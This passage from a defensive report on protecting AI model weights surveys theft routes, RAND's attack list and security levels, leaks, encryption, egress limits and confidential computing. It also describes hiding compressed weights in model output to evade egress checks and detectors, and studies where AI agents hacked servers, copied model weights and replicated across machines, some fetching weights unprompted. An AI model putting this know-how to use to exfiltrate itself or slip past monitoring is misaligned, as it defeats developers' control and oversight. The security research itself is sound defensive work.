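The transfer time assumes that all 1 TB has to be sent, but the weights could be compressed first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, with little loss of ability after some further training. At the same ratio, the example model would take 13 days to transfer at 1 Mbit/s instead of 93, plus the time for that training. This result comes from a very small model, and the paper's larger ratios are extrapolations. Still, an egress limit based on the full file size could be several times too high.

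The time needed to get hardware is harder to estimate. Hyperstack used its own servers, so its experience doesn't show how long a stranger would wait for 32 connected GPUs in a tight market. The wait could be days or longer if every supplier is fully booked. But a thief can use older GPUs if there are enough of them, and running the model at lower precision can halve the number needed. A patient thief can also rent the servers before stealing anything. A developer deciding how quickly it must respond to a theft should therefore assume that getting hardware takes no time, even though it may turn out to be the longest step.

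The loading time depends on having software that already supports the model. Kimi K3's unusual design required new code in vLLM, and Hyperstack's 11-minute load came after that code was finished. A closed model with unpublished features would have no such support. A thief might spend days or weeks reconstructing those features and might still fail. No published measurement covers this case.

The fastest restart methods would also be of limited use to a thief. The quick loader built by Zhu and colleagues needs the weights in a layout prepared for one exact configuration, and NVIDIA's snapshots need compatible GPUs in the same arrangement. Ordinary weight files load more slowly but work on a much wider range of machines, and a few minutes' delay hardly matters to someone who has spent weeks breaking in. Not having the inference code could delay a thief far longer, so a developer that guards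 its weights closely but leaves that code easy to copy loses one of the few delays that would remain after a theft.

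## How copies leave the developer's control

A model's weights can leave its developer's control in four ways. An outsider can break in and steal them, an employee can copy them without permission, a partner who holds them can leak them, or the developer can publish them. Researchers have also begun to test whether an AI agent could copy the weights.

### RAND's list of attacks

Discussions of weight theft usually use terms from RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights.

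| Category | Attacks | In general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in the developer's software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stealing or guessing a login, or tricking someone into giving it up |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that decides who may log in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a mistake in its set-up or a less protected copy |
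| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, or imitating a model from its outputs |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching a network with no outside connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from evading the locks to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier's equipment, code or access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, extorting or planting an employee |

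RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of those who commented thought a newer attack likely. Less protected copies deserve particular attention after a shutdown, because developers can easily forget old checkpoints. Imitation matters less here because a model trained on another's outputs is a new model, and Brown and colleagues note that it usually performs much worse than the original.

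RAND also sorted attackers into five classes, with budgets from $1,000 to $1 billion: amateurs, lone professionals, criminal groups and insiders, ordinary state operations, and a state's highest-priority operations. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The security levels described earlier use the same scale.

With the experts' help, RAND scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three lower classes but higher for at least one of the two state classes. Most of the other 30 are probably within reach of criminals, insiders or even amateurs, since RAND had evidence that someone had used most of the attacks it listed.

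The scores assume an average technology company with ordinary defences, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. They are therefore not the odds of losing a particular model. They also average over some large disagreements. The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but their views on physical attacks, human spying and the abilities of states varied much more. They agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

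RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to correct formatting, add acknowledgments and make one addition to the appendix that describes the attacks. Later research brought larger changes. The RAND study of algorithmic insights extended the scale to know-how in 2026, and Brown and colleagues challenged the assumption that large models are hard to move unnoticed. The scores date from 2024, when no one had yet shown an AI agent breaking into a computer and installing a model there.

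### Documented leaks, thefts and releases

The clearest cases are leaks by people who had been given the weights. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later the weights appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral also leaked. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, and that the copy was a compressed and watermarked version of an older model. RAND counts at least one of these incidents, and arguably both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best available.

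Neither leak required much skill. Each developer had chosen to give its weights to outsiders, and then depended on every recipient's staff and security to protect them. The same applies whenever a developer places weights with a cloud company, a customer or an outside tester, however well it guards its own servers.

Insider copying is better documented for know-how than for weights. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. The charges did not concern model weights, but someone able to copy that many files unnoticed might also be able to copy a checkpoint. An insider may also be working for an outsider, so RAND's list includes bribery and planting job candidates.

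RAND's count includes no confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a company and taking a frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. The count also stops in 2024, so it doesn't cover the two years since.

Deliberate releases, such as that of Kimi K3 in July 2026, produce far more copies than any leak. RAND points out that guarding a particular copy has no value once the model is public. Other companies' releases also matter to a developer that never publishes its own weights. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. If that gap persists, locking down a dangerous model may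 keep that model contained, but open models may match its abilities in less than a year.

### Compressing the weights to smuggle them out

RAND assumed that the size of frontier models would make theft easier to detect or prevent. Brown and colleagues tested how much compressing the weights reduces this protection. In their scenario, an attacker has taken over an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot bring a disk into the building. The defender limits outgoing traffic to what customers need and checks that it has the expected format. The attacker therefore has to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary output to accounts they control.

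Two formulas describe the result, where p is the chance of detection on any given day:

days needed = compressed size ÷ hidden data sent per day

chance of escaping detection = (1 − p)^days

Brown and colleagues applied this to a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 3.6 TB of weights. At the upper end of their assumptions, the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. Those figures give the following times.

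| What customers receive | Full-size weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression matters most in the first two rows, where it cuts the time needed to send out the weights from years to months or from months to days. In the last row, legitimate traffic is so heavy that sending out even the full-size weights would take only hours. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights physically separate from those that send out audio and video, so that the servers with the weights need to send only text.

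The chance of detection is the least certain part of the estimate. Brown and colleagues assume it is 0.1% a day, which means the attacker in the compressed, text-only case would escape detection 83% of the time. At 1% a day, that falls to 15%. Their model also doesn't account for the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to spot, or that the computing needed to compress the weights on the hijacked servers could attract attention.

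The thief also has to retrain the compressed copy, which still ends up less capable than the original. Brown and colleagues measured this loss of ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The original weights used 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Bits per parameter after compression | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 1.0 |
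| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The larger model did much worse, possibly because it received only a twentieth as much retraining. These results only weakly support the 1/32 ratio in the table of times. That ratio means half a bit per parameter, and the small model had already lost eight points at slightly more than that. The paper suggests that larger models may compress better, and that Llama-3-70B could shrink to 1/160 of its size. But this is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody tested what the compressed model could do. The times would be twice those in the right-hand column at a ratio of 1/16, which is roughly where the small model lost 1.6 points.

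An investigator checking whether weights left OpenAI in July 2026, for example, could not rule it out just because the logs showed no terabyte-sized transfer.

Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also regularly changed the weights, in ways that left the model's output the same, to stop an attacker from fitting together pieces taken at different times. However, they found an easy way to undo these changes and recover a useful layer of the model. Recovering a whole model was much harder.

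The third method, which the researchers prefer, hides a watermark in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second, and it remained readable after further training. The researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark, such as the one in Mistral's leaked copy, could tell a developer which server or partner to investigate, but it cannot stop a theft or switch off the stolen copy.

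### AI agents that copy models between machines

An AI agent trying to copy itself needs access to its weights and another machine that can run them. Earlier experiments gave the agent that machine, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) required the agent to break into one. The researchers work at Palisade Research, a Berkeley group that studies the risks of AI.

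Each test began with an agent on one server and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. In a single prompt, the researchers instructed the agent to take over the second server and install a model and its harness there. The agent had to find the flaw, gain control, transfer the weights and start the inference program without human help. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered a request.

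The open models, from Alibaba's Qwen series, copied their own weights. The closed models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a 119 GB Qwen model instead.

| Model | What it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own weights | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own weights | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
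| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own weights | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen weights | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen weights | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen weights | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen weights | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen weights | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen weights | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

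The headline rates leave out refusals, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's runs. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring ability, since the holder of a copy can train refusals out, but it overstates how often the models did the task as supplied. The samples are also small. With 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

Breaking into the target was often easier than getting a copy to run. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs it attempted and copied the weights in 32, but only six of the copies worked. Opus 4.6, released three months later, got most of its copies running.

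A copy could also make further copies. The researchers demonstrated one successful chain, in which Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single initial prompt. When they tested later steps separately with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, it succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

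Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first server, though nobody had suggested this. Monitoring large outgoing transfers may therefore miss new copies of an open model.

### Whether weak test networks undermine the result

The main objection to the Palisade study is that its targets were too easy. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also doubted that an intruder could send 100 GB through such a network for each machine it took over without being noticed. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication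 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that the most powerful models currently need too much hardware to spread this way.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that each target had one simple flaw, lacked a firewall and intrusion detection, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the machine to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find a poorly defended server with suitable GPUs, which the researchers think is probably the main obstacle. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but only by assuming an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. Palisade calls this figure an upper limit.

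They reply that hacking ability is improving quickly and that the study's main contribution is what happens after a break-in. They also argue that large transfers are routine on machines used for AI. This answers part of O'Reilly's point about noise, because a server with enough GPUs to run a copy is more likely than an ordinary office network to handle files of that size. It does not show that the agents could break into a well-defended server. The study did not test that directly and reports only a trend across model generations.

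None of the closed models in the experiment had to obtain its own weights, which would have meant breaking into its developer's inference servers or storage. The experiment shows that a capable agent can install a model once it has the files and a vulnerable machine to target. It provides much less evidence about whether a contained frontier model could steal its own weights first.

### Tests of the separate steps

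RepliBench, the UK government's set of 20 groups of tasks, includes that missing step. It covers obtaining weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task.

The UK AI Security Institute's latest published results, from December 2025, cover 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. According to the institute, the leading models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The tasks are simplified, and a model making a real attempt would have to complete them in sequence while avoiding detection. If it had a 60%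 chance of succeeding at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Those results may understate what current models can do, because they predate Opus 4.6, which did well in the Palisade tests at the stage where earlier models had struggled. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and Palisade's agents were following instructions, so neither set of tests shows that a model would copy itself without being told to.

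In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that models small enough to run on cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes, may be months away from spreading from one device to another. In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could perform many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. In a simplified test of the whole process, only GLM-5.2 and stronger models succeeded. They assume in their prediction that small models will keep improving at their past rate and match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

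According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the experiments did not demonstrate self-replication because they were simplified and the model directing them ran elsewhere. This is a serious gap because disconnecting that model would stop the spread. If a small model running on the devices could direct the process, there would be no central server to switch off, although Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. A frontier model could not spread this way because its weights are far too large for a television box.

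## Controlling who can read, copy and run the weights

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks showed that weights can leak through copies that outsiders hold. A developer therefore needs to know how many copies of its weights exist, and who can open them, before it spends much on protecting any one of them, because encrypting the main copy does not protect a forgotten backup. It can then remove the copies and permissions nobody needs, limit how much data can leave its systems, and encrypt the remaining copies.

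### Listing every copy

Many other controls depend on keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, so RAND placed this measure at SL2, the second-lowest of the five levels in its 2024 report on weight security. An inventory has to come first, since nobody can move or delete a copy they don't know about. The table gives typical entries, and its expiry periods are only examples.

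| Copy | How it arises | Possible owner | Example of an expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Training software saves them automatically | Lead of the training run | 30 days after the run, except for a few named checkpoints |
| Replicas | Operators add inference servers to meet demand | Head of the serving team | The day the model leaves service |
| Backups | Backup software copies whole disks, whatever they contain | Head of storage | 90 days after the backup |
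| Caches | Servers keep weights on local disks or in memory to restart quickly | Head of the serving team | 24 hours after last use |
| Copies in partner clouds | A contract lets another company host the model | Manager of that contract | The end of the contract, with proof of deletion |
| Derivative models | Staff fine-tune, compress or merge the weights | The person who made the model | The same day as the parent model |

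Each entry should also record where the copy is, which key opens it and who can read it. On the expiry date, the storage system deletes the copy unless its owner renews it and gives a reason. Old checkpoints will pile up if people have to delete them by hand.

Derivative models are the hardest to find later. A file's hash, a short value calculated from its contents, can identify exact copies but not derivatives, because changing even one weight changes the hash. A search for very large files would miss a fine-tuning add-on of a few gigabytes. The practical solution is to register each derivative when someone creates it, for instance by allowing training software to save new weights only to storage that adds them to the inventory.

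The inventory should also list every route by which someone can run the model without its files, including contractor platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the route they used gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outsider in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had already been open for several weeks. It later wrote that its February risk report had not considered these contractor platforms as a source of risk.

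### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Each extra copy is another chance for a leak. If every copy had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, a developer with 50 copies would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one, compared with 5% for a developer with five. Some copies are riskier than others, so it makes sense to delete the ones on laptops, shared research drives and partners' machines first. The developer still needs a few backups, because a disk failure could otherwise destroy a very expensive model.

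The experts RAND consulted disagreed more about how many people should be able to read the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. RAND suggested that better interfaces could ease the conflict. Most researchers need a model's answers or measurements of its internal activity, and software can supply both without letting anyone download the weights.

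*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. It proposes keeping the most sensitive weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated set of machines in a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model would run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with no direct access to the weights. Debugging would be slower, because researchers could not log in to a faulty server to inspect it.

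The draft requires two authorised people to approve any reading, copying or moving of the weights. At least one must be a custodian with the highest of the group's five internal clearance levels. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing the rule cryptographically, for instance by dividing a secret so that neither person can use it alone. An approval form enforced only by ordinary software would be much weaker, because anyone who can create a false administrator credential, as OpenAI's agents did, could switch off the check.

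Two approvers can still collude, so the US government's security guidance suggests rotating the pairs. It also warns organisations to consider what happens when someone has to act immediately. A sensible arrangement would require two people to open or restart a model but only one to stop it.

AI agents make the approvals less reliable. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues warn in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that people who must approve a flood of requests from agents may start approving them without looking. A second agent given the review may miss the same dangerous requests as the first, because models trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one dangerous request in 20. Two people whose mistakes are independent would both approve one in 400, while two copies of the same model might still approve one in 20. Requests to read or move weights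 should be rare enough for two humans to examine each one properly.

### Choosing an egress limit

Even with few copies and careful approvals, an attacker may take over a server that legitimately holds the weights. An egress limit then caps how much data the attacker can send out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

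The developer can set the limit from the size of the model and the time it expects to need to detect and stop a theft:

daily limit = smallest useful copy ÷ (days to detect and stop × safety factor)

With a safety factor of ten, the thief would have only a tenth of a useful copy when the developer stopped the transfer. The full weights of the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples take up 1 TB. They would take up 125 GB at one bit per parameter, which is slightly less than the 1.15 bits at which a small model kept most of its ability in tests by Brown and colleagues. The last column assumes four bytes of text per token.

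| Smallest useful copy | Time to detect and stop | Daily limit | Text the limit allows per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 30 days | 3.3 GB | 830 million tokens |
| 1 TB | 3 days | 33 GB | 8.3 billion tokens |
| 125 GB | 30 days | 0.42 GB | 100 million tokens |
| 125 GB | 3 days | 4.2 GB | 1 billion tokens |

A cautious developer would use the 125 GB figure, because the thief decides whether to compress the weights. It should also not assume that somebody will notice the theft within three days. Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage with 40 simulated attacks, none of them weight thefts, and ran each ten times. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time.

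With a limit of 0.42 GB a day, an undetected attacker would need 300 days to take the compressed weights. By then, open models might have caught up. The calculation assumes that all routes out of all sites share this limit. If ten data centres held the model and each had its own 0.42 GB limit, an attacker who controlled all ten could take the weights in 30 days.

An internal research model might manage with a limit of 100 million tokens a day, but a popular public service could not. This difference may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use, and each view could be right for some models.

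Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an attacker takes over the software or nobody notices the theft. To stay within the cap, they suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what is needed, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs to release.

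Because text compresses much better than weights, a developer can compress the model's answers and tighten the limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the user. Brown and colleagues also recommend limiting transfers between internal systems, so that an attacker can't simply move the weights to a server with a faster internet connection.

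Permitted traffic could still contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the model produced the output a server sends. It also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a server may send a message only in reply to an incoming request. The rule would stop a compromised server from sending data on its own, although an attacker with an account could still request replies.

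*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to detect weight theft while responses are still being sent. The method quickly detected attackers who did not know the random seed, the number that determines a model's random word choices. Some attackers who knew the seed went undetected for at least 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

At 0.03 bits per token, sending 125 GB would take 33 trillion tokens, or about 900 years under a limit of 100 million tokens a day. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens and could leave in the same traffic within minutes. Egress limits therefore protect large files but not keys, which the developer has to keep out of the servers' ordinary memory by other means.

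### Encryption, attestation and revocation

RAND's list of controls for deployed models calls for encryption of weights both in storage and in transit. That much is routine. The difficult part is deciding which machines may have the key, because every inference server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. A strong arrangement works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weight file with a data key, a random number usually 256 bits long.
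2. It encrypts the data key with a master key, which stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to store and use keys.
3. When an operator starts an inference server, the server's chips record which firmware and software they have loaded. They sign this record with an identity key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The signed record is the attestation.
4. A key service checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved configurations. It can also check that two people have approved the launch.
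5. If everything matches, the security module decrypts the data key, and the key service sends it in a form that only the approved server's protected memory can open.
6. The server decrypts the weights inside that protected memory and begins to run the model.

A thief cannot use the encrypted file without the key, and the key service would not release the key to an unapproved machine, even for an insider. The log of key requests also records which servers have opened the weights, and the developer can compare it with the inventory.

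To revoke a key, the developer tells the key service to stop releasing it. What this achieves depends on the state of each copy.

| Copy | Effect of revoking the key |
|---|---|
| Encrypted file in the developer's storage | Nobody can open it through the key service |
| Server that restarts after the revocation | It cannot load the model |
| Server already running the model | It keeps running until someone stops it and clears its memory |
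| Stolen encrypted file, without the data key | It remains unusable |
| Stolen encrypted file, with the data key | The thief can still open it |
| Decrypted copy on another machine | None |

Anyone with a decrypted copy can run it without a key or any contact with the developer, so the developer can't stop them by revoking access. Rekeying, which OpenAI used in its July 2026 lockdown, stops an old key from opening the developer's own files, but it doesn't protect encrypted copies already stolen, which the old key still opens.

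A developer can narrow the gap for its own servers by making them request permission again every few hours and erase the weights if the key service refuses. This works only while the servers run the developer's software. At SL5, RAND also calls for a key policy with no alternative way to recover a lost key. This removes a recovery route that attackers could exploit, but a mistake could make the model permanently unreadable. For the same reason, a developer can delete a model by destroying its key.

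### How far to trust the protected memory

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it, inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next major step for weight security but was not yet ready for production. By 2026, large cloud companies and chipmakers offered versions of it. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it into commercial inference. Chips from different manufacturers still lack a common attestation format. Most of the effort has gone into inference, so checkpoints made during training have less protection.

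Thiergart and colleagues found important gaps in current chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so the GPU cannot protect the weights by itself. The commercial products also aren't designed to resist physical attacks. An attacker might combine several approved operations to export data that none of them would reveal alone. Attestation wouldn't catch this, because it identifies the code on a machine but doesn't show that the code is safe.

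Some research designs address parts of the problem. With one, Ascend-CC, the user doesn't have to trust the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest allowing only fixed blocks of GPU code that engineers have checked individually and in combination. Developers could try that without new hardware, but it would make their software harder to build. They would have to ask chipmakers for any hardware changes years in advance.

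### A sealed module for the weights

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed a more radical option, a secure weight module that would store the weights and carry out all computation on them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. The device would accept requests and return answers, but it would have no instruction for reading the weights.

The module would omit the operating system, drivers and other software that an attacker could exploit on an ordinary server. Its chip would perform only the operations needed for inference. The weights would be stored in write-once memory, with a separate area for inputs and outputs. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the module could erase its contents if someone tried to open the enclosure. Before the developer loaded any weights, the module would use attestation to prove that it was genuine.

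The closest existing device is the hardware security module that holds encryption keys. Its electronics are fairly simple, whereas a module that runs model weights would need the computing power of a full GPU. A trillion-parameter model would require several current GPUs, so the enclosure would have to be large, or several modules would need secure links between them.

The module does not exist yet. Leading companies estimate that tamper resistance strong enough to withstand attacks by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. Their target is for it to slow inference by less than 10%. The module might not fit into existing data centres, and engineers would have to diagnose faults without seeing the weights or much of the device's internal state.

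The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance among the field's priorities. Neither made their list of the ten most cost-effective measures, which included cheaper ones such as incident response plans. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could benefit the company commercially.

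Even with the module, a customer could collect enough answers to train an imitation, and whoever controls the module could still run the original model. Control of the module matters more for a shutdown. The developer would need to be able to disable it, and somebody would have to decide who holds the keys that enable it again.

### Chips that need a licence

Once someone has a decrypted copy, the only technical control left is over the hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. According to Axios, withholding the licence would cut off the computing power that a rogue AI system needs.

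Refusing to renew a chip's licence could therefore stop a stolen model that encryption no longer protects. But the licence does not identify the model running on the chip, so refusal would also stop any legitimate work there. It would not take effect until the current licence expired. With 30-day licences, a thief who had just renewed could keep running the model for another month, but very short licences would leave honest customers exposed to failures of the licensing service.

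Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attackers. The larger obstacle is getting the mechanism into every cutting-edge chip, which the think tank suggests would require countries with access to the chips to coordinate. Chips sold without it would remain available, and 16 of the older H100s are enough to run the 1 TB model. Licensing new chips would therefore do little against a thief in the next few years, though it could matter more as older hardware wears out and models become too large to run on it.

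### Which controls belong to which security level

RAND's five security levels, each building on the one below, are a rough way to judge whether a developer's controls match the attackers it faces.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main controls on weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic restrictions on access |
| SL2 | Lone professionals | Few, centralised copies; disk and network encryption; outside security reviews |
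| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Fewer readers; approval by more than one person; interfaces that hinder copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Ordinary state operations | Isolated storage; egress limits enforced by hardware; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | A state's highest-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; no way to recover lost keys; eight independent layers |

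The secure weight module belongs at SL5. Chip licences fall outside the scale because they limit who can run a model instead of who can take it.

RAND's experts held almost irreconcilable views on the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations. Nobody has settled this by testing a complete SL5 system against such a state, and Gekker and colleagues note that no commercial security firm can fully simulate an attacker of that kind.

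RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues refer to a timeline of more than five years. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls for a national programme to reach it. To meet the Task Force's target, developers would have to start ordering buildings and hardware now, before they know whether they will need them.

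The task force's first draft contains no measures designed specifically to stop an AI system from taking its own weights, although many defences against states would also hinder such a system. The task force plans to cover that threat more directly in later versions.

### What the companies say they have done

Anthropic has published the most specific list of measures for protecting weights. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, it said it had introduced limits on outbound data, two-person authorisation, controls on software changes and restrictions on which programs employees' computers can run. It designed these measures to protect weights from non-state attackers. They resemble parts of SL3 and SL4, but a company that uses an SL4 control may still lack the other controls and independent layers needed for SL4 security.

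Outsiders can learn less about Anthropic's current position. The company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it has redacted details, partly to avoid helping attackers. Employees and the board can see the full version. The company also reports that it had started two "moonshot R&D" projects by April 2026, which are still research, not working protections.

Most of what OpenAI has said about its security responds to the July 2026 incident. That month, it announced strict new infrastructure controls and accepted that they would slow its research. One of the lessons in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, is that security controls need to be robust and independent of each other. RAND's higher levels follow the same principle. If one administrator credential can turn off the egress limit, approve a key request and edit the logs, anyone who holds it can defeat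 all three controls.

Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind includes confidential computing in its Frontier Safety Framework for the highest-risk models. This is a commitment about what dangerous future models would need, and it does not establish that Google's current models run that way. Gekker and colleagues also cite OpenAI's call to extend trusted computing to AI chips and a paper on confidential inference that Anthropic co-wrote, but neither is evidence of deployment.

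*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of internal models, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. If so, they could probably withstand criminals and many insiders but not a determined state. This is one commentator's estimate, and no published audit has rated any of the three companies on that scale.

Existing outside checks cover narrower questions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of the company's risk reports.

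Such reviews are useful because companies can miss their own failures for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest assessment, notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. The gap did not involve stored weights, but a missing entry in the copy inventory could also go unnoticed. An auditor could check for missing entries by listing the weight files on a few randomly chosen servers and comparing them with the developer's records.

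### What the law requires

The most direct legal duty is in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. It covers models that a provider places on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it applies to a prototype that never leaves the company.

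The Act does not specify how much security is adequate, but a voluntary code of practice signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gives more detail. Signatories agree to encrypt unreleased weights, monitor access to them, and keep a register of the devices and locations that store them. The register is close to the inventory that a developer would need anyway.

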